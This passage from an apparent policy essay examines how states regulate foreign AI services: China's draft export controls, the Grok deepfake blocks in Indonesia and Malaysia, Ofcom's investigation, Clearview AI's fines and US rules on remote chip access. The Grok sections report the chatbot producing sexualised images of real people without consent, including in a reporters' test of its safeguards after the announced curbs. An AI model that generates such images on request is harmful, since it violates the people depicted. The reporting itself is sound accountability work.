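Whether the file is easier to regulate than the chatbot therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. The file is much easier to regulate if the aim is to protect the letters of the Milan firm's clients, but much harder if the aim is to keep dangerous instructions from a few determined people, because they need only one remaining copy.

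### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has to decide which of these forms of DeepSeek's model it will allow to be exported. It already bans some technology exports and restricts others. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, an English translation of the official list, includes the July 2025 revision, which added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

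On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access to one through a website, an app or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

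R1 would presumably be exempt, since its weights have been public since January 2025. But suppose DeepSeek developed a new model that fell under the controls and kept its weights private. If a bank in Singapore wanted the model on its own server, DeepSeek would need permission to install it there, but the bank could send questions to the same model in Hangzhou through an API without that permission.

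The distinction makes sense for a government that wants to keep control of the technology. The provider of a hosted model can cut off a foreign customer at any time, but once the weights are on a server in Singapore, China depends on the bank or on Singapore's authorities to keep them from spreading. The exemption for published technology also makes sense, because China cannot take back what people abroad have already downloaded. The United States took the opposite position on API access with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

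Unlike Italy, China could enforce its rules against DeepSeek directly, because the company's only offices are there. This could create a problem for European regulators. Running a Chinese model on a German server would meet Berlin's objection to sending data to China, but under the draft, a restricted model might need a Chinese licence before anyone could install it in Germany. The draft would still let the developer offer Germans the same model through a website in China.

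## Grok in Southeast Asia and Britain: blocking and fining a foreign service

Italy's privacy authority had no legal power to make internet providers block DeepSeek. Indonesia and Malaysia could order such blocks, and over a weekend in January 2026 they did so against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Britain's law was newer and more elaborate, and it allowed fines of up to a tenth of a company's worldwide revenue. The British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation at the end of that weekend and was still gathering evidence nine months later.

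### The images

People could talk to Grok one-on-one on its own website and app, or in public on X, Musk's social network, where its account answered users' posts. In the summer of 2025 xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around the end of the year, users began giving Grok photographs of real women, and in some cases children, and asking it to undress them. On X, other users could see the results.

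The company first responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying users. Ng and Tarigan (2026) report in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that critics thought this did not fully address the problem. When the journalists asked xAI for comment, they got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

### Three blocks and their terms

Malaysia's communications regulator asked X and xAI for immediate preventive action in notices sent on 3 and 8 January, according to The Vibes (2026). Indonesia's digital ministry announced an inquiry on 7 January and blocked Grok on the 10th, making Indonesia the first country to do so. Malaysia followed on the 11th. The Philippines also blocked Grok that month, as LexisNexis notes, and restored access before Indonesia did.

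The first two governments both argued that existing safeguards were failing. Alexander Sabar, the Indonesian official who supervises online services, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective way to stop users from turning real photographs of Indonesian residents into pornography. The Malaysian regulator called its block a preventive measure while legal processes continued. It had also appointed solicitors to begin proceedings, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026), but did not say what the proceedings would involve.

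Neither government needed xAI to have an office, a bank account or a representative in its territory. Goldsmith had this kind of measure in mind in the 1990s when he argued that a state can always act on the companies that carry a foreign service to its users. But blocking is crude, because it took Grok away from everyone, including people who had used it only for help with homework.

On 14 January X announced that it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for all users, including paying ones. It also promised to geoblock the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) describes the announcement as a response to the backlash in other countries, including Indonesia and the Philippines.

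In 2000 Yahoo told a French court that it could not treat users in France differently from its other users. X could treat users differently by country, even for a single function of Grok, while leaving the chatbot's other functions running. Users can get around both national blocks and a provider's own geoblocks by appearing to be in another country.

Malaysia was the first to lift its block, on 23 January, after 12 days. Officials had met representatives of X on 21 January. The next day the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told parliament that the regulator had received 17 complaints about Grok and that X had given assurances that people could not misuse it to make sexual images. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator relied on X's confirmation that the required safeguards were in place.

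Indonesia waited until 1 February to restore access, and did so on condition that the ministry could keep supervising the service. It also asked X for a written commitment. X listed stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Sabar called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process" (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

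The blocks probably helped to change Grok, and they certainly gave X a reason to send people to Kuala Lumpur. But X was also under pressure elsewhere. By 14 January Ofcom had opened its investigation, and officials in the European Union, India and France were looking into Grok too. Nobody can say whether X would have made the same changes without the blocks.

### Whether X kept its promises

The evidence on whether X kept its promise to stop sexualised images of real people is poor, and most of it is unfavourable to X. Desmarais (2026) reports a think tank's analysis of material that people made with Grok in mid-January, which found that an overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. This finding is of limited use because X's promise did not cover all adult content.

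*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes a test in which nine reporters sent Grok a series of requests after X had announced its restrictions, often warning that the person in the photograph did not consent. According to the security company Malwarebytes' account of the test, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a second round, it produced them for 29 of 43 requests. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests.

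The failure rate fell from 82 per cent to 67 per cent, but the samples were too small for the difference to mean much. The results are not specific to Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, where X may have applied stricter filters than the reporters encountered. They still cast doubt on the assurance Fahmi had passed on to parliament the day before the block ended. That assurance relied on the company's confirmation, which was weak evidence given that a regulator with a few test accounts could have repeated the reporters' experiment in an afternoon.

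The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X had become more restrained, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The remaining problems were therefore mainly in private exchanges with the chatbot, the part of Grok that British law covered least.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it had done to protect users in Britain. X met the deadline. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides X to British users.

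Its task was to decide whether X had met its duties under the Act, not whether particular images were illegal. The Act requires a social network to assess the risk that people in Britain will encounter illegal content, and to reassess it before making a significant change to the service. The network must also take proportionate steps to prevent the worst kinds, which include intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children, and remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it. A network can therefore break the law by adding an image generator without considering how people will misuse it, but it can comply even if some illegal images get through.

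Ofcom specified that the Act does not require a company to restrict what people in other countries see. By contrast, CompuServe responded to a demand from Bavaria in 1995 by removing discussion groups for customers everywhere.

The investigation then went slowly. In February Ofcom announced a behavioural audit, in which its researchers would use X and Grok through accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. The audit was to run through March. By October Ofcom had found that unverified users could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check. X fixed the fault at once. Ofcom then dropped the parts of the case about protecting children, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

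Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's public record of the case, listed it as open on 14 October, with another update due before the end of the year. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision. If it does, X can respond before the decision becomes final. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

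Ofcom's response looks feeble next to that of Indonesia, which went from inquiry to block in three days. Ofcom argues that a fair process makes a decision more likely to survive a court challenge, and X has the money and the inclination to bring one. Musk had already called the British government "fascist" and accused it of trying to stifle free speech. Ofcom's slower investigation also found a specific fault in X's age checks, which X then fixed, a result Indonesia's faster approach did not produce. But Ofcom had still not reached a decision by October, too late to be of much use to a woman whose photograph had circulated in January.

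### The chatbots that the Act leaves out

The Online Safety Act imposes duties on social networks and search engines, and requires services that publish pornography to check that their users are adults. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

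Even when a chatbot falls under the Act, much of what it produces may not. If a man asks Grok for a fake nude picture of a colleague in a post on X, and the picture appears in the replies, the law treats it like any other content on a social network. X then has duties to reduce the risk and take the picture down. If he asks privately on Grok's own app and keeps the picture on his phone, xAI has no duties about illegal content. Grok's ability to search the web doesn't change this, because it did not find the picture by searching. If he later posts the picture on X, X has duties about that copy, but xAI still has none for having made it.

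For this reason Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's own service. It was considering a narrower case against xAI, over whether the company used proper age checks for pornography. The age-check rule can apply to AI companies. In January Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs an AI service called Joi.com, partly over its age checks (Katten, *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, 2026). It had already fined a site that uses AI to undress people in photographs. But age checks protect children from seeing pornography, and confirming that the man was over 18 would not have helped the colleague in the photograph.

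Other British laws fill part of the gap. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Before then, only sharing such an image or threatening to share it was an offence. The new offence applies to the user and not to the company whose model generated the image, but data-protection law does apply to the company. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, began its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, including how they developed Grok and whether they used people's personal data lawfully.

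### The consultation of December 2026

The government had already decided to change the Act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law at the end of April, gave ministers a power to extend the online safety rules to more AI services by regulations, without a new Act of Parliament. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* had predicted that ministers would use it to make the rules significantly stricter.

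On 8 December the government set out how it might do so. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announces a consultation that closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. The minister for online safety, Ian Murray, argued that families need the same protection from illegal content on every kind of service.

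According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the proposal would create a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision, and the government is asking only how to close the gap. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) lists generators of images, video, audio and computer code among the services in scope, and the government also mentions tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service produces illegal content, such as fraud, terrorist material or encouragement to suicide, and take steps to reduce it. The consultation also asks which services, if any, should be exempt.

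The change would close a classification gap that, in Grok's case, oddly made the duties of two companies under the same owner depend on which window a user had typed into.

The new duties may be harder to enforce than the old ones. The January scandal came to light because Grok posted its pictures publicly. Private conversations are not visible in this way, and the government points out that chatbots talk to one person at a time, often for hours, which makes harm harder for regulators to find. Ofcom would have to rely on test accounts, complaints and its power to demand information from the provider. If a provider abroad ignores the demand, Ofcom can fine it for that too, though it has had trouble collecting fines. The rules would presumably not apply to somebody who runs an image model on a home computer, since no provider would be serving that person.

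### Fines that nobody pays

Ofcom had told a House of Lords committee that collecting fines from foreign services was difficult, and the committee asked for figures. Oliver Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online safety work, replied in a letter on 6 October 2026 that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total (Griffiths, 2026). Two of the providers had paid a total of £135,000.

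That is less than 2 per cent of the money. Some of the rest may not have been due yet, since Griffiths refers separately to companies that had missed their deadlines.

Ofcom can collect a fine fairly easily from a company with assets in Britain. It gets a judgment from a British court, and bailiffs can seize property to pay the debt. If the company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom must first find out who is behind it and where their money is, often with help from foreign police or private investigators. Some providers have incorporated in places whose company registers reveal very little, and Griffiths believes they did this to avoid enforcement. Even after Ofcom finds the owners, a foreign court may decline to recognise the British judgment.

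These figures are weak evidence about what would happen to a large AI company. Most of the services Ofcom has fined are small, most are overseas, and few involve AI. Ofcom chose them because they presented particular risks to British users. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and more likely to have British assets to pursue if they don't. That is reasonable, but Ofcom has not yet tested it on a company the size of X.

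An unpaid fine doesn't always mean that a service has ignored the regulator. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a demand for information, and announced at the same time that the provider had introduced the checks. Other services withdrew from Britain by blocking British internet addresses. If the rule is meant to keep children away from pornography, Ofcom got most of what it wanted in both situations, whether or not it ever collects the money.

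If other providers see that a site can break the law until Ofcom fines it, then comply without paying the fine, they have little reason to comply earlier.

### Court orders against a website's suppliers

Ofcom also has a stronger tool than fines. Under what the Act calls business disruption measures, it can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it in Britain. These companies, unlike the website, usually have British offices and a lot to lose. Like the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, the orders work through companies within the state's reach, but a judge has to approve them first.

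The judge may grant an order only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom calls such an order a major intervention and says it is unlikely to seek one routinely, because of the effect on freedom of expression. In January 2026 it warned the provider of a suicide forum that it was prepared to apply for one.

Griffiths's letter describes several weaknesses in the present rules. To get an order, Ofcom has to show that the service is still breaking the law. It therefore cannot get one if a site blocks British users when an investigation begins, even though the site could reopen to them the following week. Ofcom would like to be able to apply in advance in such cases. It also cannot get an order solely because a provider has not paid a fine, and it wants that changed too.

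A third problem is that, in practice, Ofcom needs almost as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. A court can make an interim order before an investigation ends, but only if Ofcom shows that a breach is likely. It suggests that reasonable grounds to suspect a breach should be enough when there is an urgent risk of serious harm. It also wants the law to state clearly that an order can cover copies of a blocked site at new addresses without another hearing. Because a court would still have to make these orders, Griffiths adds that Parliament might let Ofcom itself order a provider to take temporary action in an emergency.

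Most of these changes look sensible, but the one about unpaid fines is harder to justify in full. It would let Ofcom seek to block a site that now obeys the law, which would deny access to lawful users. The existing test is whether an order would prevent significant harm, and an unpaid debt to the regulator is not that kind of harm. An order to payment companies seems better because it would cut off the provider's British income and leave the site open to readers, though it would have less effect on a free service that earns nothing in Britain.

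Blocking a chatbot would be fairly effective in one respect, because nobody can copy a hosted model from outside, whereas a blocked video site may have dozens of copies elsewhere. To get around the block, a provider such as xAI would have to open new addresses itself. But any number of small websites could offer an open-weight image model, and Ofcom would have to pursue each one.

### Clearview AI

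Blocks and payment orders both depend on the foreign company wanting users in the country that is trying to regulate it. Clearview AI, a company based in New York, does not need users in Europe. It has collected billions of photographs from the public web, so its database may include a person in Athens who has never heard of the company. Police forces use its system to identify people by their faces.

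Clearview has received some of the largest fines that European privacy regulators have imposed on an AI company. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not obeyed the French regulator's order. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and as of October 2025 there was no public sign that Clearview had paid any of it. Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it because it had no place of business and no customers in the Union. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

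In Britain, the Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023, reasoning that the company served only foreign police and security agencies, whose activities British data-protection law did not cover. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 7 October 2025. It held that the law does apply because Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that a private company is not exempt merely because its customers are foreign governments. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal, so the ruling did not itself require Clearview to pay.

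The judgment settled a question of jurisdiction to prescribe. The Commissioner was right to value it, because other companies that collect photographs from abroad do have British assets. But it does not make enforcement against Clearview any easier. Police in Florida could go on searching British faces even if a British court ordered internet providers to block Clearview's website, and Clearview has no British subscriptions for a payment company to cut off.

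Later in October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austria could not enforce a conviction against the company's servers in America either, but a criminal case might make the managers reluctant to travel to Europe.

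## Chips and rented computing: how US export controls came to cover remote access

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced of these chips to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country and use them over the internet without breaking American export law.

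Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to use a thousand advanced Nvidia chips. A dealer who ships them to Shanghai needs an American licence. A dealer who sells them to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs one too, because the requirement has covered Chinese-headquartered buyers everywhere since 2023. Quartz (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department confirmed this in guidance in May 2026. But if an independent Malaysian operator bought the chips and rented them to the company, nobody needed a licence. Engineers in Shanghai could log in, upload their data, train a model and download the weights.

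### Why renting was not an export

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls under a 2018 statute. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a bureau notice about a different rule, summarises the statute as covering exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. An item can be a physical good, software or technical know-how. An export takes it out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country.

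Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but the United States claims legal authority over these chips because the factories use American technology. A dealer in Singapore may therefore need US government permission to sell a Taiwanese-made chip to a buyer in Shanghai.

When a Malaysian operator rents out a chip, the chip stays in its rack and the customer receives only the results of calculations. In January 2009 the bureau concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the rules apply, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. A 2011 opinion added that a cloud company does not export the data its customers store with it, and so needed no export licence to let foreign staff maintain its systems. The bureau reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote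 Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

The bureau treated software the same way. A company that let foreigners use a program on its American server exported nothing, provided they could not download the program and received no code or licence key. If they could download it, the company needed to check whether the program required an export licence.

These opinions were reasonable when the bureau wrote them. A typical customer rented computing to run a website or process payroll, and treating each login as an export would have made cloud companies check huge numbers of harmless users. The opinions became a problem once the US began using chip controls to try to stop Chinese companies from training advanced AI models, because a company can train a model just as well on a rented chip.

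### How much computing Chinese companies rented

Nobody had to report these contracts, so the evidence is incomplete. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre equipment installer Introl, gives two examples from the months before January 2026. INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, secured contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese provider.

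Some of the companies renting computing to Chinese firms were American. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about an earlier export rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relates that by November 2026 the Wall Street Journal was describing giant data centres in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies.

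*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bureau had begun to map this legal trade by August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. Chinese companies could see that new restrictions were likely. Some asked data-centre operators abroad to reserve capacity before the rules changed, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters story of 12 November, which Bot Mutiny summarises in *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

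Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents computing in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. This was legal, but American authorities also suspect the company of illegally diverting restricted chips to China. An inspector could detect diversion by counting the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but the count would not show who was using them.

### The bill in Congress

On 13 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Gear Live, a technology site. The bill, introduced by the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security explicit authority to control remote access to items that already need an export licence, including chips, wherever they are located.

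On 15 January the bureau published a rule that made it possible to sell some Nvidia chips, including the H200, to China. The Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, lists the conditions. A seller may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers for use in the United States, a laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the sales and the interest in cloud restrictions as mixed signals about what the United States wanted.

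The condition on customer screening set a small precedent. The bureau could make the sale of a chip depend on what the buyer would later let other people do with it, even though the bureau could not require a license for remote access itself.

The Senate had not voted on its version of the bill by the summer. In mid-November an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), mentioned only the bill's passage through the House. On 4 December *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in the chip-research newsletter SemiAnalysis, listed the bill among pending legislation.

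### The November rule

The bureau acted before the Senate had, releasing a 132-page interim final rule on 16 November that took effect on the 19th without the usual period for public comment beforehand (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule applies while the public comments on it, until 19 January 2027.

Concern about Megaspeed partly explains the rule's timing. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of that company, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to it. Huang was back at Nvidia by early December. The bureau issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National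 Security Council with writing it. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a person to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when that person has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau will decide applications case by case. The bill in Congress would treat remote access itself as an export, and some summaries wrongly describe the rule as doing the same.

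In the Malaysian example, Nvidia's dealer must now apply for a licence before delivering the chips if it knows that the operator will rent a large number of them to the company in Shanghai. Export law defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so the dealer cannot protect itself by not asking who the operator's customers are. The rule also applies if the operator rents the chips to a reseller that supplies the Shanghai company, because it covers indirect access.

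The operator might have no Chinese customers when the chips are delivered and sign one a year later. The operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence before supplying a significant volume of computing, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove this requirement. Export law's usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply.

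Data centres that already had such customers when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau threatens future shipments because it would have trouble shutting down servers already installed abroad, for example in Johor.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see on social media and shopping sites. The bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption leaves a good deal of ordinary business unrestricted, but it requires an operator to know what a customer does with the chips as well as who the customer is. A company like ByteDance needs computing both to recommend videos and to train language models, and it can switch a rented chip between the two tasks by changing the software.

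A separate part of the rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. This applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports them, so an American cloud company can stock a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The bureau also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten those countries' access to chips.

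In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and created an export category for the unpublished weights of the most powerful models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security has now formally removed most of it, including the category for weights, which would have controlled AI models directly. American law therefore has no licence requirement specifically for model weights, while China's draft controls would restrict companies from deploying some models abroad. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised the separate question of whether letting foreigners use a hosted model can itself be an export.

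### What 12 million means

Under the rule, computing is significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. Aggregate TPP measures how much arithmetic a group of chips could do each second.

A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits (binary digits) of the numbers it works with. Chips do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. The official formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count both operations, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length, as long as that speed doesn't rely on skipping zeros in the data.

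Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The abandoned Diffusion Rule implies a similar figure. It allotted many countries 790 million TPP each, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip.

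The B200, a chip from the newer Blackwell family, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Nvidia sells both chips in servers of eight, so an operator reaches the threshold with about 95 servers of the older chip or 42 of the newer one. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they came to about seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 chips would come to 45 times the threshold.

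DeepSeek's training of V3, the model on which it built R1, gives an idea of what a company could do while staying just below the limit. DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. It used 2,048 of them, well over the threshold, and finished in about two months. With 757 chips, just under the threshold, the same run would take about five months. The rule would therefore slow such a run but not prevent it. Today's leading models take far more computing than V3 did, and a company that tried to train one on 333 B200s would be far behind its competitors by the time it finished.

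The threshold measures capacity at one moment, regardless of how long the customer keeps it. A Chinese company that rents 300 B200s for a year gets six times as much computing as one that rents 600 for a month, but only the second rental is above the threshold. Counting chips is much easier than auditing a year's use, so this may be an acceptable drawback. As chips improve, customers will also reach the threshold with fewer of them, unless the bureau raises it. This tightens the control automatically, but it will eventually restrict customers who want computing for quite modest purposes.

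### Governing a service through a chip

Chips are in many ways easier to regulate than hosted services. A handful of companies supply the most advanced ones, which are expensive and have to be physically shipped across borders. A chip such as the H100 can't be duplicated by copying a file, as software can. A thousand of them need a building with a large power supply, which inspectors can visit to count the chips.

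The rule also gives the United States some power over companies that have no office or bank account there. Italy had trouble with DeepSeek because the company needed nothing from Italy. A Malaysian data-centre operator, however, needs more chips every year to stay in business and cannot easily buy equivalent ones elsewhere, so the threat of losing the next shipment may influence it more than a fine would. The same threat gives Nvidia's dealers a reason to question customers before selling to them.

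An operator that counts its chips knows how much computing it rents out, but not who is using it. The rule requires data centres and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. A Singaporean start-up that rents 400 B200s may have a Chinese parent behind two holding companies, and Ofcom's experience with unpaid fines shows how little some company registers reveal. Even someone at an honest start-up could let a friend in Shanghai use its account. The operator might notice, for instance from customers' IP addresses, but those are easy to disguise.

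To keep companies from evading the controls by spreading chips over several buildings, the bureau adds together the computing at "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The rule on linked sites should work fairly well against training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in constant communication. It may work less well against running a finished model, since each copy needs only a few chips. A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s from each of several unconnected operators and serve a different group of users from each.

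The rule covers foreign data centres, so it has no effect on chips that are already in Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. China records imports of servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records shipping to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sent them, but it shows that many servers arrive through other countries. Servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, too high for ordinary machines. These figures include legal trade and cannot establish how many restricted chips reached China, but they are good evidence that some get past shipping controls.

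The other exception, which Nanos and colleagues point out, is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Moving a chip from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, and under the old opinions neither is logging in from Shanghai. American officials could enter such a data centre far more easily than one in Johor, so the gap is in what the rules count as an export rather than in enforcement. The Remote Access Security Act could close it, because it would cover remote access whether or not the chip had left the country.

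Chip controls also have to take effect before a model is finished. If the company in Shanghai finishes training in January 2027, it can download the weights and run them on whatever machines it has in China. When the Malaysian operator's 90 days expire in February, the bureau can stop the next training run but can do nothing about the downloaded weights.

### Can the bureau do this?

The usual objection to a rule on remote access is, in Gear Live's words, that "a remote login is not a shipment". The bureau's statute concerns items, and Congress would have little need for a new bill if that statute already covered logins.

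The November rule largely avoids this objection by regulating the delivery of the chip. Governments have long blocked exports to buyers who would use the goods dangerously, and the 2018 statute expressly lets the bureau restrict exports for particular end uses. The legal basis for restricting a shipment of chips to Malaysia looks solid when the dealer knows that a Chinese company will rent them.

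The argument is weaker when the chips were already in Malaysia and the operator takes on a new customer, because the chips neither move nor change hands. The bureau can reply that its regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change in end use, so a transfer occurs even though the chips stay where they are. That reading is defensible, but the operator could answer that the end use has not changed, since it bought the chips to rent them out and still does. It could also cite the 2009 opinion, on which it may have relied when it built the data centre.

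The rule makes assertions about the legal status of past deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls several of them "contestable". Operators have good reason to worry about these assertions. The bureau can change its interpretation for the future, but it would be unfair to penalise a company for doing what the bureau's own published opinions had allowed. Wiley sees less of a break with the past, and says the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

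An operator would find it difficult to challenge the rule in court. The 2018 statute exempts the bureau from most of the ordinary procedures for making rules and challenging them in court, so the operator would probably have to argue that the bureau had gone beyond the statute. It might also hesitate to sue the agency that decides whether it can buy more chips. The bill still matters to supporters of the rule because passing it would remove much of the legal doubt.

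### The first weeks

Businesses reacted before the bureau had time to decide many applications. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro, two American server makers, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver machines already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

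AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article, reports that the newsletter was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also predicts that Chinese developers will train more of their models in China and run them on chips abroad. Delayed contracts can resume if the bureau grants licences, so the total does not reliably measure the rule's lasting effect.

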